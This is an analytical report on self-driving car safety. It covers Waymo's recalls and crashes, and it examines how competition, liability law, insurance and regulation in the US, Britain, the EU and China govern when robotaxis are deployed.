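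The freeway fault seems to have been older than the school-bus fault. Waymo's first freeway recall covers software going back to March 2022, but the company only began offering freeway rides to some passengers in November 2025. A weakness like this can stay hidden for years because the cars rarely meet the conditions that expose it, then appear when the operating domain expands, even if the software hasn't changed.

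Another old weakness appeared in April 2026, when an empty Waymo on a 40-mile-per-hour road detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed but didn't stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo responded the same day by keeping its whole fleet away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This apparently wasn't enough, because Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May after its cars entered flooded streets.

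BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* counts the school-bus recall as Waymo's fourth in two years, so the four that the company filed in 2026 bring the total to at least eight. Two of these concern closely related freeway faults, which matters more than the total because it suggests that the first remedy was incomplete.

### One power cut, many stranded cars

A fault can be harmless in one car and serious when it affects many at once. Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis gets stuck for an hour once a year. If these failures are independent, usually no car in the fleet will be stuck, and a small recovery crew can cope.

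In December 2025, a fire cut the power to part of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stalled at dark traffic lights. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026) reports that at least 63 cars had to be retrieved and that one emergency vehicle was delayed for 40 minutes. Waymo had to shut down its service. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, so these figures warrant some caution, but far fewer than 63 stranded cars can make city streets impassable.

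A blackout can also overwhelm remote assistance. If each of 600 cars normally needs a minute of help every two hours, five agents can handle the average load. If failed traffic signals raise that to a minute every five minutes, the company needs 120. Hiring that many people for an occasional blackout makes little sense, so cars need to be able to cross a junction without working signals, or at least get out of the way, without help.

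### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a queued car and hurried across the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 miles per hour where the limit was 25, just beyond a 15-mile-per-hour zone. It braked but hit her near its right headlight, and she reported minor injuries.

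Waymo maintains that its car did better than an attentive human driver would have. The facts that the NTSB has published so far aren't enough to tell whether this is true, because they don't include how far the car was from the girl when she came into view or how fast it was going when it hit her.

Both matter a great deal. Suppose she came into view 10 metres ahead and the driver braked as hard as in the earlier examples. A driver who responded in 0.75 seconds would stop just short of her, while one who took 1.25 seconds would hit her at about 16 miles per hour. The result depends on the response time Waymo assumes, as it does with the model driver in Waymo's release tests.

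The comparison also ignores how fast a human would have approached if it assumes that the driver was going at 17 miles per hour. At 10 miles per hour, even the slower-reacting driver would have stopped about 3 metres short of the girl. NHTSA (2026) noted that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles were nearby. A careful driver might well have slowed down more in those conditions. Waymo's car may have reacted faster than a person could after the girl appeared and still have approached too fast.

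### Correcting a whole fleet at once

Shared software also lets a developer correct every car with a single update. Waymo installed its school-bus correction on more than 3,000 cars in 13 days, and it restricted an even larger fleet on the day of the flood incident. No campaign could change human drivers that quickly, because drivers don't learn from each other's fines. Austin has laws, cameras and fines to stop people from passing school buses, yet five drivers passed the same bus in January.

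Developers with a large fleet can also find out sooner whether a repair has worked. For the fault that occurs once every 5 million miles, the failure-free formula requires about 15 million miles without a recurrence to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate has fallen at all. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week covers that distance in less than a month, while one that drives 100,000 miles a week takes almost three years. But showing that the fault has become ten times rarer requires 150 million miles without a recurrence, which takes even the large fleet about nine months.

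Being able to correct every car at once is an advantage over human drivers, but it depends on finding every important cause, and updates can spread new faults as quickly as they remove old ones. The school-bus fault came from an update. Correcting one bad interaction between two features is probably easier than preparing a car for roadworks, because crews arrange cones differently every night. Three Waymo cars entered the closed lanes near Burlingame more than four months after the company finished its June freeway update.

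Because it takes so long to confirm a repair, the developer must decide how much to keep driving in the meantime. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. In an email on 24 November 2025, NHTSA asked whether the company would comply (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused the district's request because it believed its recent updates were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

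Waymo had an even stronger reason to pause a few weeks earlier. It knew the cause by the end of October but didn't finish updating the fleet until 17 November, and one of its cars received a citation for the fault on 14 November. Keeping cars away from school buses for a few hours a day until the update was finished would have been a minor restriction. After the update the choice was harder, because human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses, would have replaced some of the robotaxis. Waymo could support its refusal to pause by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars have encountered and how many they have passed.

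## How competition, liability and regulation set the pace

American developers largely set their own pace. Austin's school district, for example, could ask Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to school, but could not force it to. Investors and competitors push developers to move faster, fear of a ruinous crash slows them down, and federal regulators mostly step in after something has gone wrong. Britain, the European Union and China require approval before deployment, though there is little evidence yet on whether this makes driverless cars safer.

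### The reward for being first

The first company to open in a city can sign up passengers and collect driving data before it has any competition. Investors had put $160 billion into autonomous driving by 2022, according to an Automotive News figure in Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024), though hardly any driverless cars were earning money at the time.

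Some companies also reward executives for fleet size. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award for Elon Musk. One of its targets is a million robotaxis in commercial operation, regardless of their crash rate.

Delaying deployment is also expensive. At the rate Aurora was losing money in late 2025, six more months of testing would cost it about $400 million. Zoox had a demonstration fleet of 105 robotaxis but needed a federal exemption before it could charge for rides, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026).

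A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would let companies earn money from passengers and freight during testing. According to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026), this would turn test programmes from a cost into a source of income. Developers would then have less reason to cut testing short, but more of the public would ride in cars still being tested.

### When one company's crash hurts the others

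Suppose a company can release its software now or test it for six more months. Releasing now is worth $600 million in saved costs and early customers, but it adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a crash that ends the programme. If the programme is worth $10 billion, that added risk costs the company $500 million on average. This is $100 million less than the company gains by releasing now, so it releases.

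But the same crash might cost its competitors $4 billion in lost customers, permits and investment. Their expected loss is $200 million, which the company that releases early doesn't pay. The industry as a whole therefore has an expected loss of $100 million from early release, even before counting the harm to the people in the crash.

There is some evidence that a crash at one company affects what others do. Toyota and Nvidia suspended their road tests after Uber's crash in Tempe. Brookings also links that crash to most carmakers' decision to offer driverless rides instead of selling driverless cars. That probably overstates the crash's influence, because GM had told investors about its robotaxi plans four months before it.

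Surveys by the American Automobile Association show little effect from Cruise's crash in October 2023. The share of people afraid of self-driving cars had already risen from 55 to 68 percent by early 2023, and it barely changed in the early 2024 survey. A competitor can even benefit from another company's crash, as Waymo did when Cruise left the market.

A company with more to lose has a stronger reason to wait. If the programme in the example were worth $15 billion, the added risk would mean an expected loss of $750 million, and the company would keep testing in its own interest. For a start-up worth $2 billion, the expected loss would be $100 million, so it would be tempted to release even if it had enough cash to last the six months.

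Waymo is the best example of a patient approach succeeding. Alphabet funded it for more than a decade before it had a public driverless service, and it now has by far the longest driverless record in the United States. But Cruise also had a rich parent company and still expanded too fast. Patient investors give managers the means to be cautious but don't ensure that they will be. These few company histories can't show how much competition by itself lowers safety.

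### Who pays when the software drives

Someone hurt by a careless human driver normally claims against that driver, whose insurer pays. A robotaxi has no human driver, so anyone it injures has to claim against the company that runs the car or the one that built it.

A person injured by an autonomous vehicle can have a harder case to prove than one injured by a human driver. A victim suing a human driver may only need to show that the driver ran a red light. In a product liability case, the victim generally has to show that the product was defective, which for driving software can mean obtaining the car's data and paying experts to interpret it. If a pedestrian has a broken wrist and $40,000 in losses, and the experts would cost $100,000, few lawyers would take the case.

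An Ohio bill would require robotaxi companies to carry $1 million in insurance. In News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio lawmakers push to get ahead of driverless car regulations*, the injury lawyer Mike Maillis objects that the bill could force victims to prove a design flaw. He wants a higher insurance minimum and strict liability, under which owners or manufacturers would pay for injuries without that proof. Cruise reportedly paid more than $8 million to the woman its car dragged.

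Strict liability would make developers pay for more of the harm they cause, which would give them more reason to delay an unsafe release. Lawmakers would still have to decide for which injuries a developer is liable. Most of Waymo's rear-end crashes, for example, happen when another driver hits its car, and making Waymo pay for those would penalise it for other people's driving.

A federal bill on driverless trucks, the BUILD America 250 Act, would leave most questions of liability to the courts. It would give the manufacturer of a Level 4 or 5 truck the duties of a human driver. But the bill states that it creates no new right to sue and does not expand strict liability, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*.

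Britain has a simpler way for victims to get compensation. Under a 2018 law, the insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the injured person first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, so the victim doesn't have to wait while the two companies dispute whether the software was at fault.

With driver assistance, courts may divide the blame between driver and manufacturer, as the Florida jury did in the Benavides case.

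### Insuring a product that keeps changing

An insurer usually prices a policy from past claims. When a customer has too few claims to base a price on, the insurer blends the customer's record with the average for similar customers, and gives the record more weight as it grows.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies this method to Waymo's crash reports from four cities. Waymo had 10.2 reported crashes per million miles in Austin, compared with 5.6 across all four cities. Because the cars had driven only about 7 million miles in Austin, the method gives the city's own record a weight of about 12 percent and estimates a rate of 6.1. Phoenix's record, which covers 47 million miles, gets a weight of 46 percent.

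These weights assume that risk stays roughly the same, as it does for most human drivers. Each software release for a robotaxi fleet makes older claims a weaker guide to its risk.

Insurers know even less about a city where the cars have never driven. The paper's estimate for a hypothetical service in Boston ranges from 0.14 to 8.3 crashes per million miles, and for Miami the top of the range is about 250 times the bottom. The middle estimates, around 1 per million, also look too low, since every existing city had at least 2.9. They may be low because they leave out the effect of the software version involved in most of the crashes, which multiplies the rate by about six in the model. The method did no better than simpler ones at predicting a city left out of the data, though by the paper's calculation, reliably detecting an advantage would take about twelve cities.

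High insurance premiums would probably not slow a risky release by much. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If each cost $100,000 and Waymo paid for all of them, the bill would be about 7 cents a mile. A release that doubled the injury crash rate would add another 7 cents, a small part of a fare of several dollars a mile. A large company can also carry the risk itself, so an insurer's doubts need not delay the release. Fear of a ban or a very large verdict is likely to deter risky releases more.

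### Why verdicts come too late to change a release

The Benavides jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash, and Tesla had replaced the software many times by then. Waymo's faulty school-bus release was in use for about three months, and a lawsuit can't realistically stop a release that quickly.

Settlements come much sooner. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. But other developers can't learn what went wrong from a confidential settlement, and in this case they eventually learned it from the NTSB's investigation.

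Verdicts can affect later releases because developers try to avoid losing more cases. The $243 million award against Tesla is roughly 0.25% of its annual revenue. One award of that size wouldn't force the company to change course, but a long series of them might.

### Approval before release, correction after it

Regulators can examine a car before it reaches the public or act on problems afterwards. Most do some of both, but they differ in how much evidence they demand beforehand.

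| Place | Evidence before release | How officials can stop a service |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal rules | The manufacturer's own certification that the vehicle meets equipment standards | Defect investigation and recall |
| California | Test miles in each phase and a safety case | Refuse, restrict or suspend a permit |
| Texas and Arizona | Mainly the company's written statements | Suspend or withdraw permission |
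| Britain, under its 2024 Act | Evidence that the car meets the national safety test | Refuse, suspend or withdraw authorisation |
| European Union | Documents, an audit and physical tests | Refuse or withdraw type approval |
| China | Official product tests, then a limited trial | Refuse or end a pilot permit |

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which cover equipment like brakes and mirrors but not how well software drives. In its decision on Zoox's exemption, NHTSA wrote that "there are no performance requirements" for a system that replaces the driver, as quoted by Axios. NHTSA added that it could not demand a higher level of safety from the software when deciding on an exemption.

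Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so the company needed exemptions from parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers and rear visibility, but it did not need federal approval for the software that drives the car. Tesla certified the Cybercab itself and did not seek an exemption.

Zoox's exemption, granted in July 2026, covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. According to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), NHTSA can issue "Operational Authorizations" that expand as Zoox's technology matures. Carscoops (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Zoox must file extra reports and publish a map of where its cars operate, and that the government can withdraw the exemption over a serious safety problem. NHTSA therefore has more direct control over Zoox than over Waymo, whose cars have steering wheels and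 needed no exemption.

A federal standard for driving would be hard to write because the law requires standards to be objective. An inspector can measure a stopping distance and get the same answer every time, but a repeatable test for whether a car approaches a school carefully enough is much harder to write. NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first such standards in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, so the standards are unlikely to be in force before 2029.

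Until then NHTSA relies on recalls, which can correct millions of cars but can take a long time to obtain. The agency opened its Autopilot investigation in August 2021, and Tesla filed the recall 28 months later. California's DMV, which can simply suspend a permit, took 22 days to stop Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and six days to bar Waymo from freeways after the construction-zone incident near Burlingame.

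### Easier crash reporting

NHTSA can't act on faults it doesn't know about, so it relies heavily on its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (NHTSA, 2025), in force since 16 June 2025, keeps that duty but relaxes the details, including the deadlines.

| Crash | Automated driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
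| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Less severe crash with more than $1,000 of damage | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

Robotaxi companies must also report some crashes with less damage, for example when no other vehicle was involved. A crash counts even if the car touched nobody, as long as someone alleges that its braking or steering contributed. Companies no longer have to file monthly reports when they have had no crashes, and multiple companies no longer all have to report the same crash.

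Earlier reports included many duplicates and trivial bumps, and the changes probably remove a lot of them. But Consumer Reports (2025) objected that the changes do not meaningfully address underreporting. The five-day reporting period starts when a company learns of a crash, and Tesla did not learn of every Autopilot crash. Companies can still ask NHTSA to keep the written account and the software version confidential, and they don't have to report mileage.

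A company that fails to report fully and truthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Cruise's $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports was about 1 percent of that maximum. The order expires in 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

### What Congress has not passed

By late November 2026, Congress had not passed a national law on driverless vehicles. The BUILD America 250 Act came closest. A House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). It would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring truck makers to show, through a safety case, that their trucks are at least as safe as human-driven ones.

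The bill never reached a vote of the full House, according to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026). Land Line expected Congress to extend the existing highway law, which would leave the next Congress to decide whether to continue with the bill or start again in 2027.

The SELF DRIVE Act, which covers cars and trucks, would prevent states from banning automated driving systems. It would also replace the Standing General Order with a national database. A draft described in FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026) would have made companies report their commercial miles every quarter, filling the main gap in the current data. However, the version introduced in February would give companies ten days after learning of a serious crash to report it, twice the current limit.

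Another bill responds to robotaxis that obstruct emergency crews. In July, NHTSA told developers it had found "a clear pattern" of such interference (Mondaq, *Green Lights And Red Flags*, 2026). The bill would require companies to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and to keep their cars out of an area within two minutes of an official notice (Holland & Knight, 2026). Both requirements are easy to measure, so they avoid the difficulty of writing a test for good driving.

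The Department of Transportation published a national strategy in September, but it is not binding. Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA will continue to rely on defect investigations, recalls and crash reports.

### California, Texas and Arizona

Under California's earlier rules, according to Brookings, a manufacturer had to state that it had tested the car and "reasonably determined" that it was safe. A company that wanted to charge passengers also needed approval from the Public Utilities Commission. When the commission let Cruise and Waymo expand in August 2023, one commissioner acknowledged that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers.

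Cruise had passed every step of a strict permit system less than two months before its car dragged a pedestrian. The DMV's power to take the permit away protected the public. The rules adopted in April 2026 require a safety case, which should provide better evidence at the start, but they have been in force too briefly to judge.

Texas had no state permit for driverless cars until 2026, when a law passed in 2025 began requiring companies to get authorisation to run them commercially. As in Arizona, the company mainly certifies that its car can obey traffic laws and come to a safe stop, and gives emergency services a plan for dealing with the car. Neither state sets a minimum number of test miles. Even so, KANW's *Advocates urge New Mexico lawmakers to enact stricter regulations* (2026) counts Texas and Arizona among only six states that require permits or authorisation. New Mexico lets companies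 test if they give five days' notice and their vehicles obey traffic laws.

The lighter rules seem to speed up deployment. All of Tesla's 3.1 million driverless miles were in Texas and Florida, while it kept human operators in its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area. It is much harder to tell whether California's rules make cars safer. Waymo's injury rate is lower in Austin than in Los Angeles, but the roads differ and the company uses similar software in both cities.

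A strict state can also protect people in other states. When California barred Waymo from freeways, Waymo suspended driverless freeway service in other states too, and Cruise stopped nationwide within days of losing its California permits. This works only for companies that operate in California, because a developer with driverless cars only in Texas has no California permit to lose.

### Britain, the European Union and China

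Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which self-driving cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a higher standard than average human driving. A company has to take legal responsibility for how the car drives, and officials can suspend or withdraw its authorisation.

Koopman estimates that unimpaired drivers in the United States travel about 200 million miles per death, according to Brookings, more than twice the national average of 84 million. A fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show that it matches unimpaired drivers. British officials will therefore have to rely heavily on simulation, data from common crashes, and judgement, as Waymo's Safety Board does.

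The full British scheme is due in the second half of 2027, though the government said in 2025 that it would allow small driverless pilots from spring 2026. It is too early to know how the Act will affect safety, but it has been slow to take effect. By the time the scheme is fully in force, Waymo will have carried the public without drivers for about seven years.

The EU uses type approval, in which a national authority approves a vehicle design before anyone can sell it. Under rules from 2022, the authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, examines its safety documents, and tests the vehicle on a track and on roads. After approval, the manufacturer must report serious incidents, and each member state decides where the vehicles may operate.

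Those rules suggest a target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of driving. At 25 miles per hour, that is one death per 250 million miles, so a developer would need about 750 million miles without a death to demonstrate this rate. The 2022 rules also limited approval to 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, the vehicles approved in one year would take a decade to cover that distance. The limit reduces the harm a bad design can cause, but it also prevents the developer from proving that the fleet meets the target.

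China allows automated cars onto its roads through pilot programmes. Cities have let robotaxi companies remove their safety drivers in stages. For cars sold to the public, a national programme announced in 2023 requires official product tests and then a trial in a limited area. The first two Level 3 models received approval in December 2025, one for speeds up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and the other for speeds up to 80 km/h in Beijing.

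In March 2025, three students died when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier on a motorway in Anhui province. The car's driver assistance had been steering until seconds before the crash. The following month, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what such systems can do and not to use customers to test unfinished software. It also tightened control of over-the-air updates. This addressed a weakness in approval before release, since a manufacturer can use updates to change how a car drives after officials have tested it. There are no good public figures on whether the tighter control reduced crashes.

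Official approval may also make people more willing to accept driverless cars. More than 300 were operating in Wuhan in 2024, and a resident quoted by Brookings saw little need to worry because "it must have passed safety approval". That kind of trust would help a bad system spread as well as a good one.

### The complaint about delay and the complaint about experiments

Supporters of faster deployment can point to rules that do little for safety. Federal law requires warning devices on the road around a broken-down truck, which a driverless truck can't put out. In 2023, Aurora and Waymo asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead, and submitted studies in which drivers reacted similarly to the beacons and the required devices. The government refused, and Aurora got a limited waiver only in October 2025, after a lawsuit. A two-year dispute over beacons is hard to defend, but Reason's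 *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026) slightly overstates the problem by calling the rule a de facto ban, since Aurora had begun driverless runs five months before the waiver.

The missed launch dates between 2015 and 2019 came mostly from unfinished software, and the American legal system hasn't stopped Waymo from reaching 271 million driverless miles. But Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, argues that the biggest obstacle to safer cars is the trial lawyers who profit from injuries. Lawyers do have a financial interest in how lawmakers write liability rules.

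Cathy Chase, president of a highway safety group, told Axios that the government was favouring mass deployment of driverless vehicles when "there's no evidence yet that they're safe". Her criticism is fair for companies with few driverless miles, but not for Waymo. KANW reported that Rod Montoya, a Republican legislator in New Mexico, told a committee that driverless trucks could relieve a shortage of drivers, but that he was not looking forward to "us being the guinea pigs".

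A bill in Washington, D.C. would add a driverless testing phase, allow passenger service by 2028 and cap the number of autonomous vehicles at 800 across all companies, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* (2026). If 800 Waymo cars each replaced 50,000 miles of human driving a year, and performed as well as they do elsewhere, they would prevent about 124 injury crashes a year, and delaying their deployment would forgo that benefit.

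But a company with Cruise's crash record could fill the same 800 places. A limit based on each company's published record would make more sense, since it would let Waymo start with hundreds of cars and a newcomer with a few dozen. To set such limits, the city would have to make every company report its mileage.
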